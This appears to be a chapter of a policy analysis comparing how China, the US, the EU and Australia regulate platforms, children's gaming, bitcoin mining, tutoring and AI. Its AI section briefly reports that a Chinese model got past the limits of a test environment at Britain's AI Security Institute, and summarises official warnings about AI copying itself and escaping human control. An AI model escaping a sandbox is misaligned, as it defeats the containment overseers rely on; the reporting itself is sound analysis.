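Congress has passed only one law aimed at a large platform, and its target was TikTok, a very popular app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In April 2024 it ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban, because members feared that the Chinese government could obtain Americans' data or influence what they saw. ByteDance sued, but the Supreme Court ruled the law constitutional on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline (Bernard 2025, *A TikTok Ban Timeline*). The ruling came less than nine months after Congress passed the law.

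On his first day in office, Donald Trump suspended enforcement of the TikTok ban for 75 days and had the attorney general write to TikTok's business partners that they would not be breaking the law. Lawfare points out that the law's provision for delay was much narrower. Trump then issued four more orders. Companies such as Apple and Google were relying on the attorney general's letter to protect them from penalties of up to $5,000 per user, or about $850 billion for roughly 170 million American users. Brookings' *The TikTok ban that wasn't* quotes the internet company Akamai, which warned its investors that it had "no assurance" of escaping liability if the politics changed.

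In September 2025 Trump declared that a proposed deal satisfied the law. According to the House Republican Policy Committee's summary, his reasons were that Americans would control the apps, a joint venture would run the recommendation algorithm and content moderation, and the American company Oracle would store users' data.

The sale closed in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX together own 45 per cent of the new company, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). Firms connected with ByteDance's existing investors own nearly a third, and ByteDance keeps nearly 20 per cent. ByteDance also licenses the algorithm to the new company, which may conflict with the law's ban on the two businesses cooperating to operate a recommendation algorithm. When the deal was announced, Lawfare seriously doubted that it met the law's requirements.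 The Center for American Progress' *The TikTok Deal Leaves Many Questions Unanswered* adds that the terms may never become public.

China's government also had a veto, because its export rules had covered recommendation algorithms since 2020. The outcome needed the consent of both presidents, while Congress had no further say. American courts rarely let outsiders sue to make the government enforce a law, so supporters of the original ban could do little. The delay also mattered in the case against Meta, because it kept TikTok, one of the two competitors that Boasberg relied on, in business.

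### Europe's advance rules

The European Union used to pursue platforms one offence at a time, as the United States does. In June 2020 the European Commission opened a case against Apple for forbidding music streaming apps to tell iPhone users about cheaper subscriptions outside its App Store. The Commission fined Apple €1.8 billion in March 2024, nearly four years later.

By then the EU also had the Digital Markets Act, which lists things that the largest platforms, called gatekeepers, may not do. The Commission therefore no longer has to prove a monopoly and its harmful effects in each case. For example, gatekeepers may not prevent app developers from steering customers to better offers elsewhere. The Commission opened a case against Apple under this rule on 25 March 2024 and fined it €500 million on 23 April 2025. The case took 13 months, compared with 45 months for a very similar complaint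 under the old law.

Apple changed its terms in June 2025 but introduced new fees for developers. In July it challenged the fine in the EU's General Court. Zhang, who used to work in Brussels, told The Cognitive Revolution that American technology companies almost always challenge such fines in court. The judges usually side with the Commission, but companies occasionally win, and officials do not hold a grudge against companies that sue.

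### The cases compared

The times in this table run from the formal opening of a case (for TikTok, from the passage of the law) to the first binding order or completed sale.

| Case | Time to a binding remedy | Who could appeal | Was the order carried out? | Did the firm's market position change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ant** (China) | 1 day for the halt, 32 months to the final fine | Ant did not contest it | Yes | Worth far less, but Alipay is still one of two leading payment apps |
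| **Alibaba** (China) | 3½ months | Alibaba, which accepted the fine | Yes, according to the regulator in 2024 | Lost business to Pinduoduo, which was already growing |
| **Didi** (China) | 2 days for the app's removal, a year for the fine | Didi, which accepted the fine | Yes | Smaller share, but still the largest |
| **Trip.com** (China) | 6 months | Trip.com, which promised to comply | Under way | Too early to tell |
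| **Google search** (US) | Just over 5 years | Both sides, and both did | In part, with disputes over details | Still dominant |
| **Google advertising** (US) | 3 years 8 months | Both sides | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |
| **Meta** (US) | None after 5 years | The FTC, which did | Nothing to carry out | Kept Instagram and WhatsApp |
| **TikTok** (US) | 21 months | ByteDance, which lost | A year late, and perhaps not fully | New owners, same app |
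| **Apple** (EU) | 13 months | Apple, which did | Apple changed its terms and added fees | App Store still dominant on iPhones |

Chinese officials acted faster in every case, and no company fought them in court. The last column varies much less. Neither country's government has removed a leading platform from its position, and a competitor helped bring about the largest change, at Alibaba.

### What speed can show

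The Chinese cases are strong evidence that officials prevail in disagreements with platform companies, but weaker evidence that they deal with problems quickly, because the times in the table start only when the authorities choose to act. The online retailer JD complained to regulators in 2015 that Alibaba was making merchants choose between the two companies. Counting from then, Alibaba's fine took more than five years, about as long as the Google search case. JD also sued in 2017, and a Beijing court did not order Alibaba to pay it 1 billion yuan until December 2023. A private company in China that has to use the courts may wait as long as the American government does.

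The United States looks worse again if we count from the start of the offence. Google began paying Apple for exclusivity in 2005, twenty years before the final judgment.

Most of the American cases tried to change an established business, which is slow in China too. After halting Ant's share sale in a day, Chinese officials spent nearly three years reorganising the company.

The European case suggests that a government can act reasonably quickly while still allowing companies to challenge its decisions. The Commission saved time because legislators had already decided which practices to forbid. Apple kept its right to appeal but had to change its terms in the meantime. The American handling of TikTok was quick for a similar reason until the president intervened.

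Whether speed is worth having depends on how often a quick decision is wrong. Suppose a monopoly costs the public h a year, and a quick procedure ends it 4.5 years sooner than a slow one. Suppose also that a share q of the companies accused have done nothing wrong, that only the slow procedure can tell which, and that an order against an innocent company does damage of C. The quick procedure is better when

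4.5h(1 − q) > qC

If h is $1 billion and a quarter of the accused are innocent, quick decisions are better as long as a mistaken order costs less than $13.5 billion. A mistake would probably cost much less than that if the order were narrow, such as one letting hotels list their rooms on other sites. It could cost much more if the order frightened the founders and investors of other companies, as the order against Didi did.

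Companies are less likely to feel such fear when the reasons for a decision are published. Mehta's opinions in the search case are more than 500 pages long, and a company that reads them can work out fairly well which contracts it may sign. Didi's competitors learned in July 2021 that officials could punish a company for a foreign share sale under a rule about buying equipment, and they could not know which rule officials might use next.

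## Whether government orders change what people and firms do

Regulators knew where to find Alibaba and Didi, and each company had billions of dollars to lose by resisting. Orders about how children spend their evenings or what people do with spare electricity are harder to enforce, because they apply to millions of households and small businesses, most of which officials will never visit. China's government issued several such orders between 2019 and 2021, and researchers have since measured some of the results.

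### Limits on children's gaming

In November 2019 the Chinese government told gaming companies to stop under-18s from playing online for more than an hour and a half a day, or three hours on public holidays. Companies also had to shut them out between ten at night and eight in the morning. Officials said they wanted to protect children's physical and mental health.

Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, checked whether heavy play fell. They used records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games and track players. The records cover 7 billion hours of play in China, on 2.4 billion player profiles, from eleven weeks before the rule to eleven weeks after it. China has fewer people than that, so many players must have had several profiles. Play counted as heavy if it exceeded four hours a day on six days of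 a week. Before looking at the data, the researchers decided to treat only a twofold change in the odds of heavy play as important.

Heavy play rose slightly, from 0.77 to 0.88 per cent of profiles in an average week. The odds therefore changed by a factor of

(0.0088 ÷ 0.9912) ÷ (0.0077 ÷ 0.9923) ≈ 1.14

This is far below two. Belgium, Poland and Sweden had larger increases over the same weeks, so there is no reason to think the rule backfired. The researchers also followed 10,000 people who had played in all 22 weeks and found no fall among them either.

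The study's main weakness is that Unity does not record players' ages. Tencent, China's largest gaming company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4 per cent of playing time on its games in September 2020. If Unity's players were similar, every child in China could have stopped playing and total playing time would have dropped by only about 6 per cent. Average playing time rose by 7 per cent, from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week, so a modest rise among adults could have hidden a large fall among children. Zendle and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out, though they find it more plausible that the rule did not work.

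Unity's customers are also mostly small developers. Tencent said it was complying, but the government would have struggled to check tens of thousands of smaller companies, and children may have moved to their games. The study is good evidence that heavy play did not fall across this part of the industry, but much weaker evidence about how long children were playing.

The government tightened the rule in September 2021. Minors may now play online games only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Companies check each player's identity number and log minors out when the hour ends. Unity's records again show no fall, but they don't include players' ages, and surveys that do give a different result.

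The economist Zhejian Wang (2026), in *Restricting Video Games in China*, used a national household survey to compare minors with adults, whom the rule did not affect. He estimated its effect as

(change among minors) − (change among adults)

This comparison removes the effect of anything that changed for both groups, such as the pandemic, as long as it affected them equally. An earlier version of his paper, which concentrates on high-school students aged 16 to 19, found that the rule cut minors' time online by 56 minutes a day. The published version describes compliance as "substantial but incomplete". Each round of the survey had fewer than a thousand high-school students, so the exact number of minutes is uncertain.

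Younger children seem to have cut back too. Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, surveyed 2,715 children averaging nearly 11 years old, who reported playing for 60 minutes a day before the 2021 rule and 44 minutes after it. The researchers put compliance at 93.6 per cent, but 44 minutes a day is about five hours a week, and the rule normally allows three. Zhou and colleagues point out that offline games, which the rule does not cover, may explain some of the difference. Children's reluctance to admit breaking the rule may explain some of it too. Xiao (2025), in *Mainland China's 2021 restrictions on under-18s' video game time*, criticised the team's earlier work for leaving out the 2019 limits, which already applied during the "before" period.

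The most common way around the rule is to borrow an adult's account. According to the earlier version of Zhejian Wang's paper, parents and students reported that about a third of minors did this. A parent who lends a child a phone and an identity number in effect overrides the rule, and officials are unlikely to find out.

The government got much of the behaviour it ordered, but even where the rule worked, its benefits have so far been hard to find. The government had said it wanted healthier children, yet Zhejian Wang detected no clear gain in physical health, no clear increase in study time and no short-run improvement in school results. He found some signs that minors' mental well-being got slightly worse. He also found no robust effect on the scores of 19,203 final-year students who sat a practice university entrance exam in the city of Binzhou five months after the rule began.

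### The ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners compete to earn new bitcoins by solving puzzles on specialised computers, which use a great deal of electricity. In 2021 the Chinese government banned mining, citing financial stability and the need to save energy.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, estimates each country's share of the world's bitcoin mining power from data that groups of miners supply. *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) gives its figures for the period before the ban, and *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) gives those for the following weeks. The centre published its next update as *Bitcoin mining* (2022). For recent years, Reuters (2025) cites estimates from Luxor, an American mining services company, and *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) updates them.

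| Date | China's share of world mining | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Cambridge |
| April 2021 | 46% | Cambridge |
| July and August 2021, just after the ban | About zero | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge |
| October 2025 | 14% | Luxor |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | Luxor |

The world's total mining power fell by 38 per cent in June 2021, roughly China's share at the time, so many Chinese miners did switch off. But the reported figure of zero is probably wrong, because nobody could have built hidden sites for a fifth of the world's mining within a month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks it more likely that some miners kept running and hid their location by connecting through foreign servers, then became less careful once the immediate danger had passed.

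Many others shipped their machines abroad. The American share of mining rose from 17 per cent in April 2021 to 35 per cent in August, and by the end of the year the world total had almost recovered. A study cited by Cambridge's researchers suggests that the move worsened Bitcoin's environmental footprint. Chinese miners had spent the rainy season in Sichuan, where hydroelectric power was plentiful, and some of the places they moved to had dirtier electricity.

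The remaining miners stay because electricity is cheap. One in the western region of Xinjiang told Reuters that much of the power generated there cannot reach the rest of the country, so people use it for mining. A source at a manufacturer of mining machines said that local governments short of cash had built too many data centres, which left computing capacity idle. Making and selling the machines is still legal in China. Canaan, one of the largest manufacturers, made 2.8 per cent of its sales there in 2022 and 30.3 per cent in 2024.

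A simple calculation shows why a ban like this wears thin. Suppose a miner earns a profit of π a year, owns machines worth M, and has a chance p of losing them to inspectors. Mining is worth the risk, roughly, when

π > pM

A bitcoin miner who risks machines worth 400,000 yuan for a profit of 100,000 should stop if the chance of getting caught is above one in four. If the price of bitcoin rises and his profit doubles, the chance has to be above one in two to deter him. Beijing can set the penalty, but the chance of getting caught depends largely on local officials, who can see an unusual electricity bill and decide whether to ask about it.

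Inspectors in Xinjiang shut down mines in December 2025, taking about 13 per cent of China's capacity offline, according to Philpot's report for the second quarter. He thinks operators mostly moved elsewhere in the country rather than giving up.

China's share of mining is much smaller than it was in April 2021, but it had already fallen by almost 30 percentage points in the nineteen months before that, a decline the ban did not cause. The leadership succeeded if it wanted to push most of the industry abroad, but it has failed for five years if it wanted to end mining in China, which still ranks third in the world.

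### The ban on for-profit tutoring

In July 2021 the Party and the government banned companies from making a profit by teaching school subjects to children in their nine years of compulsory education. Tutoring firms had to become non-profit organisations or close, could no longer raise money on the stock market, and could not teach these subjects at weekends or in the holidays. The Party and the government promised that the order would reduce children's workload and their parents' spending.

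Firms obeyed quickly. The education ministry reported that by the end of February 2022 the number of tutoring centres teaching school subjects in person had dropped from about 124,000 to 9,728, and the number of online providers from 263 to 34. New Oriental, one of the largest companies, dismissed 60,000 people. Researchers estimated from online job advertisements and company registrations that about 3 million jobs disappeared within four months. Many of the people who lost their jobs were recent graduates, a group already struggling to find work.

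It is harder to say how much tutoring stopped. In a survey that Beijing Normal University published in March 2022, 83.5 per cent of students said they were not taking lessons in school subjects outside school. But this was at the height of the campaign, when families with secret tutors had good reason not to tell a state university. Some former employees of the closed companies began teaching in private homes, or advertised themselves as housekeepers or live-in companions. In October 2023 the ministry introduced fines of up to 100,000 yuan for organising unlicensed tutoring, which suggests that the lessons had not ended.

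Parents told Reuters in 2023 that they were paying more for these lessons than they had for the old classes. A tutor who teaches one child at a time and risks a fine will charge more than a company with thirty children in a room. If a family halves its hours and the hourly price doubles, the family spends as much as before and the child learns less. Reliable national figures on what families now spend are scarce, because illegal lessons do not show up in company accounts and parents may leave them out of surveys. Richer families can best afford the higher prices, so the ban may have widened the gap between rich and poor that it was partly meant to close.

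The order did not change why families want tutoring. Chinese universities admit students almost entirely on the result of one exam, and *China: Autocracy 2.0* (David Yang, 2024) cites evidence that students who just reach the mark for an elite university do better in the job market than those who just miss it. Each family gains by tutoring its own child and loses if only other people's children have tutors. This is the same involution that the carmakers face. The government could reduce the pressure by creating more good university places or by making the exam matter less, but both would take years, and closing companies does neither.

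By late 2024, Reuters was reporting that officials had quietly eased their enforcement. The economy was weak, and tutoring had been a large employer.

### Australia's minimum age for social media

Democracies also give orders that are hard to enforce. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required ten large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Companies that fail to do so can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

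Most platforms already had a minimum age of 13, but hardly anyone took it seriously. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that about 80 per cent of children aged eight to twelve had used social media in 2024, some of them through a parent's account. The new law gives companies a reason to look for children they had been willing to ignore.

In January 2026 Australia's regulator announced that the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The country has roughly 2.5 million children aged eight to fifteen, so that is nearly two accounts per child. The companies acted quickly, but the figure doesn't measure how many children stopped using social media, because a child can open a new account with a false date of birth or watch videos without an account. The regulator acknowledged that some children still had accounts and that it was too early to say the platforms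 were complying fully.

Chinese gaming companies can check a player's identity number against a government database. Australia's parliament chose a less intrusive approach and barred platforms from making an official identity document the only way to prove one's age. Platforms therefore also estimate age from a person's face or behaviour, but these estimates are least reliable for people close to 16. As a result, some children will get through, and some adults will have to prove that they are adults. Australians who care about privacy may think these drawbacks acceptable.

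Two teenagers backed by a campaign group, and separately the company Reddit, asked Australia's High Court to overturn the law. No Chinese teenager has had a comparable way to challenge the gaming rule. But neither country gave the affected children a vote, and surveys before the Australian law took effect found that large majorities of adults supported it.

It is too soon to know whether Australian children are better off. The regulator is working with researchers from Stanford University on an evaluation that will follow young people over several years. There is reason to wait for its results, because Zhejian Wang found that a rule can cut teenagers' screen time by an hour a day without much change in their grades or health.

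In the gaming, tutoring and Australian cases, large companies mostly obeyed the orders. Gaming firms installed the identity checks, tutoring chains closed, and platforms deleted accounts, because each had a licence or a large business to protect. Households have less to lose and are harder to monitor. They can also cooperate with the people they buy from, as when a parent and a tutor both want a lesson and neither will report it.

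### Why orders weaken on the way down

Families and miners are only part of the explanation, since an order passes through several levels of government before it reaches them. This is the principal-agent problem, and Yang usefully describes how China's leaders have tried to deal with it.

Yang thinks every autocracy has two basic problems. Its leaders cannot make promises that people fully believe, because nobody can hold them to their word, so officials and entrepreneurs have less reason to work hard for them. The leaders also lack reliable information, because they have restricted the elections, newspapers and independent groups that would supply it. Under Mao, the Party relied on fear, which made its information much less reliable. Local officials sometimes exaggerated good news to show their loyalty, and Yang attributes the famine of 1959 to 1961, in which an estimated 30 million people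 died, partly to poor information.

From the 1980s, in what Yang calls Autocracy 2.0, the Party replaced much of the fear with rewards. The main reward was promotion, through the same contest between local officials that feeds involution in industry. A city's Party secretary competed with the secretaries of other cities in the same province, and those whose economies grew faster were substantially more likely to be promoted. The contest was an unwritten custom, but officials could see who won. It also meant that if Beijing wanted growth and could measure it, it did not have to know how each city achieved it.

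The same arrangement works badly for orders that conflict with growth. A county in Xinjiang with electricity it cannot otherwise sell earns income from a Bitcoin mine and loses that income if it enforces the ban. A city that closes its tutoring companies has to find work for their teachers. The leadership can also judge officials on whether they carry out such orders, and it does withhold promotion from those who let protests get out of hand. But each added criterion makes the contest for promotion less clear. Officials will put most effort into whatever their superiors can count, and hidden computers and secret lessons are harder to count than protests.

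Yang notes that local officials may also withhold information that would reveal poor government and damage their careers. The central government gets around this partly by tolerating some angry social media posts and small protests, which show it where trouble is building up. The experiment with 2,103 county governments also suggests that local officials worry about complaints to their superiors. These methods work best when someone has a grievance. A family that has secretly hired a tutor has no reason to complain, so the central government can't tell from its silence whether it is obeying the rules.

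Reports from industry are filtered in a similar way. In 2022 China's government-backed gaming association declared gaming addiction among minors "basically solved", as Feng reported in *Chinese industry body declares initial victory in reducing video game addiction*. The association's evidence was that more than 75 per cent of young gamers played for three hours a week or less. But the figure was already about 68 per cent before the 2021 rule took full effect, according to the earlier version of Zhejian Wang's paper. The association's members also hoped that good news would persuade the government to relax its restrictions.

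China's leadership also often governs by campaign. When it makes something a priority, local governments move inspectors on to it and results improve, but the inspectors eventually have to return to their other work. The leadership can sustain a campaign for years if it cares enough, as it did with zero-Covid, but only for a few things at once. People who expect a campaign to end may therefore wait instead of complying. This failed for the property developers who tried it in 2020, but it has worked for many of the bitcoin miners and private tutors who tried it in 2021.

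Yang thinks the promotion contest has been breaking down since 2012, when Xi began an anti-corruption campaign that has punished or held back more than 4.7 million officials. Loyally carrying out central policy has become a much stronger predictor of promotion, and local initiative brings less reward. This could make orders more likely to be enforced, because officials who want to look loyal will at least try to enforce them. But it probably also makes the information reaching the leadership less reliable, because few of those officials will report that the leader's policy has failed. Yang sees a risk that China will drift back towards the older kind of autocracy, with better technology, though he admits that it could take another path.

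### Trying a policy out first

A government that gets poor reports from lower-level officials can still learn by testing a policy in a few places before applying it everywhere. China has done this on a larger scale than almost any other country, and many scholars credit the practice with much of its economic success. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Shaoda Wang and Yang (2021) used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 experiments that central ministries started between 1980 and 2020. About 54 per cent became national policy. The leadership let most of the rest lapse, which suggests that it does drop ideas that disappoint it.

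The national planning commission says that test sites should be fairly representative of the country, but they were richer than other places in 80.7 per cent of the experiments. When ministries tested a carbon trading scheme in 2011, for instance, they chose Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and four other places, all among the most developed in China. There can be good reasons to start where a policy is most likely to succeed, but Wang and Yang trace nearly half of the bias to officials' own interests. Ambitious local politicians wanted to take part, and ministers favoured places where they had political connections.

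Local politicians also made sure the experiments went well by spending almost 5 per cent more on the policy area during a trial. Those with the best chances of promotion increased spending most. The national rollout did not come with this extra spending.

A small example shows how the two problems add up. Suppose a policy raises incomes by 6 per cent in rich places and 2 per cent in poor ones. Let s be the share of test sites that are rich, n the share of the whole country that is rich, and e the extra effect of the additional spending, in percentage points. The trial then exaggerates the policy's national effect by

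(s − n)(6 − 2) + e

If 80 per cent of the test sites are rich but only 30 per cent of the country is, and the extra spending adds 1 percentage point, the trial overstates the effect by 3 percentage points. Leaders see incomes rise by 6.2 per cent in the trial and expect the same elsewhere, but incomes nationwide rise by only 3.2 per cent.

Leaders could correct for this if they knew about it, and Wang and Yang tested whether they do. Some cities received a windfall from land sales in the middle of a trial. These windfalls had nothing to do with whether the policy was any good, yet ministries were significantly more likely to adopt policies whose test cities had received them. The adopted policies then worked best in places that resembled the test sites, which were usually richer. In the version of their paper published in 2025, Wang and Yang conclude that the central government is "not fully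 sophisticated" in how it interprets the results.

Other governments make similar mistakes. American "nudge units" are teams that test small changes to things like official letters, and Wang and Yang cite research which found that the effects of these changes shrank when agencies applied them more widely. But they also cite evidence that the American states that adopt new policies first are only slightly richer or otherwise more favourable than the rest. The federal government does not choose those states, and their governors do not compete for promotions from it.

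China's ministries started 76 policy experiments in 2013 and roughly half as many in 2020. Wang and Yang attribute part of the decline to ministries taking direct control of staff and budgets that local governments used to manage. A ministry with this control can expect its orders to reach county offices with fewer changes, but fewer local governments are free to try the policy another way, so the ministry has less evidence of how the alternatives would have worked.

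## How far each government steers artificial intelligence

Steering AI is easier for a government than supervising families or bitcoin miners, who are far more numerous. The most powerful AI models come from a few dozen companies at most, and they need enormous data centres. China has written far more rules for AI than the United States has. In ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a discussion among specialists after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, one contributor mentions dozens of Chinese regulatory documents on AI that generates text or images, and says the American government has relied mostly on older laws. The contrast became less stark on 12 June, when American officials forced a leading developer to withdraw its two best models.

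### What a Chinese developer must do

A company in China can train a model for its own research without registering it. Its main duties begin when it offers the model to the public. Measures in force since August 2023, and the accompanying technical standard, require four steps before release.

1. Check the training data. Staff read at least 4,000 samples, and at least 96 per cent must be free of illegal or harmful content.
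2. Test the answers. The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, puts a sample of them to the model, and needs acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent.
3. Test the refusals. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of one set of questions, which it ought not to answer, and no more than 5 per cent of another set, which are harmless.
4. Submit the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Officials can run their own tests before they register the service. The company also files a description of its algorithm.

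If a model produces something illegal after its release, the company must stop the output, correct the model and report the incident. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label what their models generate with a visible notice and a hidden mark in the file. Social media platforms must look for the hidden mark and warn users when they find it.

The list of 31 risks begins with incitement to overthrow the state. It also covers discrimination, trade secrets and privacy, but nearly all of it concerns what a model writes. Rebecca Arcesati warned that "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy. These tests mostly serve the Party's control over what machines produce, and they show much less about whether people could stop a model doing something dangerous.

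A model can also pass and still give many forbidden answers. If users ask a million forbidden questions a day and the model refuses 95 per cent of them, it still answers 50,000. Companies therefore also filter questions by keyword and keep monitoring after release.

The regulator did not get everything it first wanted. Its April 2023 draft required companies to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, and to retrain within three months any model that had given a forbidden answer. The final version, which six other agencies also signed that July, required only effective measures to improve the data, dropped the three-month deadline and exempted research. Comparing the two texts shows that somebody persuaded the regulator to give way, but not whether it was the companies or the ministries that want the industry to grow.

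Chinese courts have been fairly lenient about harm that AI causes. According to *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026), the Supreme People's Court now holds the provider of a generative model liable only if the provider was at fault. Judges expect more care from providers as their systems become more autonomous, and are stricter about robots.

### Virtual companions and dismissed workers

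China's rules on humanlike AI, which led Alibaba and ByteDance to take features offline in July 2026, also forbid companies to offer minors a virtual partner or relative. California has addressed the same worry with milder rules. Since January 2026 it has required companies to remind minors at least every three hours that they are talking to software, and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill because he feared it would keep minors off chatbots altogether. The Chinese ban is clearer, but children can get round it by borrowing a parent's account, as about a third of minors apparently did with the gaming limits.

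Two rulings on employment are more surprising. In one, described by ChinaFile, a man in Hangzhou supervised the quality of a large language model's output. After an upgrade, his employer said AI could do much of his work, offered him a lower-paid job and dismissed him when he refused. The court found the dismissal illegal and ordered compensation.

In a similar case in Beijing, the employer relied on a clause in Chinese labour law that lets a company end a contract after a "major change in objective circumstances". The arbitrators replied that adopting AI was the company's own business decision, so it could not treat the result as an external shock. Critics of Ellul and Land make a similar argument about technology in general, that people choose it and are responsible for it.

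The rulings make replacing people more expensive without preventing it. Chinese law sets the compensation for illegal dismissal at twice the normal severance pay, which is roughly

monthly wage × years of service

A worker who earned 20,000 yuan a month for five years would normally get 100,000 yuan and now gets 200,000. An employer that saves his whole wage recovers the extra 100,000 yuan in five months. He can ask for his job back instead, but few people want to return to a company they have just sued.

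An American in the same position would usually have no claim, because employers in nearly every state can dismiss people for any reason the law does not specifically forbid. Chinese workers therefore have more protection from AI on this point. Two cases do not settle the law, though, because Chinese judges do not have to follow earlier rulings as American judges do. A contributor to ChinaFile reports that lawyers who advise Chinese companies already expect the companies to consider retraining or reassigning workers before dismissing them. The contributor thinks the Party cares about this because mass dismissals could threaten social stability, but that it will struggle to reconcile that concern with its wish for faster innovation.

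### Official warnings about loss of control

Chinese officials have written about machines escaping human control since September 2024, when the Cyberspace Administration oversaw the country's first AI safety framework. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the framework's drafters could not rule out that a future AI would obtain resources, copy itself and compete with people for power. They expanded the framework in September 2025, adding that AI's intelligence might increase suddenly and unexpectedly, and making "preventing loss of control" a principle. Neither version is legally binding.

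In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies turned some of this into guidelines for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and undoing an agent's improper actions, and users should have the final say over its decisions. These measures come much closer to controlling what a machine does, but developers still need to improve their controls. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

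Some of the Chinese government's concern is about foreign AI. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's infrastructure. He also called for quickly setting up a comprehensive system to control AI risks, as China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports.

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official of the national planning commission, promised faster work on a basic and comprehensive AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) ("China will speed up basic, comprehensive AI legislation"). He also promised safety standards for the whole life of a model. 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) ("China fits AI with a 'safety valve'") adds that companies would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. In return they would get time to adjust and "sandboxes"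 for testing new products under looser supervision. The government would also monitor AI's effect on jobs.

China still has no national AI law. The cabinet included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan. In July 2026 the planning commission said it would speed up the law, Sina Finance reported, and it said so again in November. The leadership has now spent more than three years on this law, although it can stop a share sale in a day. It may be waiting to see how the technology develops, or officials may disagree about how far to restrain an industry they are also trying to expand.

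Legal scholars have also written their own drafts. One from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would require companies that provide agents to let users withdraw their permission and shut the agent down. A company that punished an employee for reporting a danger would have to pay at least twelve months' wages. Specialists outside government can influence Chinese lawmaking through such drafts, although officials decide whose to use. For example, a professor who led a draft of China's privacy law later helped write the law itself, which the legislature adopted in 2021.

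### The Qiushi essay

The strongest official warning so far appeared in the Party's theory journal on 16 November. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that people did not intend and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, cited in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers thought it was only the journal's own view. The journal's website published the passage again on 27 November, which suggests that its editors did not regret it.

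Qing Yuan's essay proposes better technology for detecting risks, limits that nobody may cross, help for poorer countries, and enough room for industry to experiment. It also criticises unnamed countries for restricting exports. Because rival powers distrust one another, it suggests that they begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief. This may be a sensible way to build trust, but it is slow, and the essay describes the danger as already visible. The essay does not ask anyone to slow AI development. When Anthropic called for that, the Global Times, a Party newspaper, dismissed the idea as a Cold War tactic.

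### The drive to spread AI

China's targets for using AI are much more specific than its plans for restraining it. In August 2025 the cabinet called for adoption of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A year later a vice-minister of industry, Xin Guobin, told reporters that AI was largely integrated into every stage of industry from research to maintenance, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). His ministry promotes the industry and helps write its standards. Local officials can count the factories that have adopted AI far more easily than the accidents that caution prevented, so they have a clearer reason to promote adoption than restraint.

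Baidu's robotaxi service kept growing after taxi drivers in Wuhan protested against it in the summer of 2024. The drivers said the driverless cars were taking their customers. A trip that cost 18 to 30 yuan in an ordinary taxi cost 4 to 16 yuan in a robotaxi. One taxi company asked the city to limit the robotaxis, and the complaints spread widely on Chinese social media. Baidu reported 899,000 rides across all its cities in the second quarter of 2024 and 3.1 million in the third quarter of 2025.

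In January 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxis outside New York City. Drivers' organisations campaigned against the plan, and she withdrew it a month later because too few legislators supported it. New York's drivers had more influence than Wuhan's. It is less clear whether New Yorkers as a whole had more agency, since passengers who wanted cheaper rides didn't get them, while passengers in Wuhan did.

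The Chinese government also puts a national goal ahead of companies' preferences when it presses them to use domestic chips. In 2025 officials discouraged the largest internet companies from buying certain Nvidia chips and told state-funded data centres to use Chinese ones. In August, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried, with official encouragement, to train a model on Huawei chips and had failed. The chips were not good enough for training, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's for that and kept Huawei's for running the finished model.

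American policy pushes in the same direction. Washington allows Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's second-best type of AI chip, the H200, under licence. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had ordered few (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thought China was trying to build its own chips and was probably many years behind. We can't tell from the orders alone whether Chinese officials forbade the purchases or the companies held back, perhaps because they feared Washington would change its policy again.

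### Who sets the laboratories' goals

Afra Wang, a writer who follows both Silicon Valley and Chinese technology, argues in ChinaFile that Chinese laboratories depend on America for more than chips.

1. Americans name things. Chinese researchers use terms such as "vibe coding" that people in Silicon Valley invented, and so divide up the subject in the same way.
2. Americans decide what counts as the frontier. When Anthropic treated skill at writing software as the way to build AI that improves itself, Chinese laboratories all began to pursue it too.
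3. To some degree, Chinese laboratories learn from American models directly, by training their own on the answers, a method called distillation.

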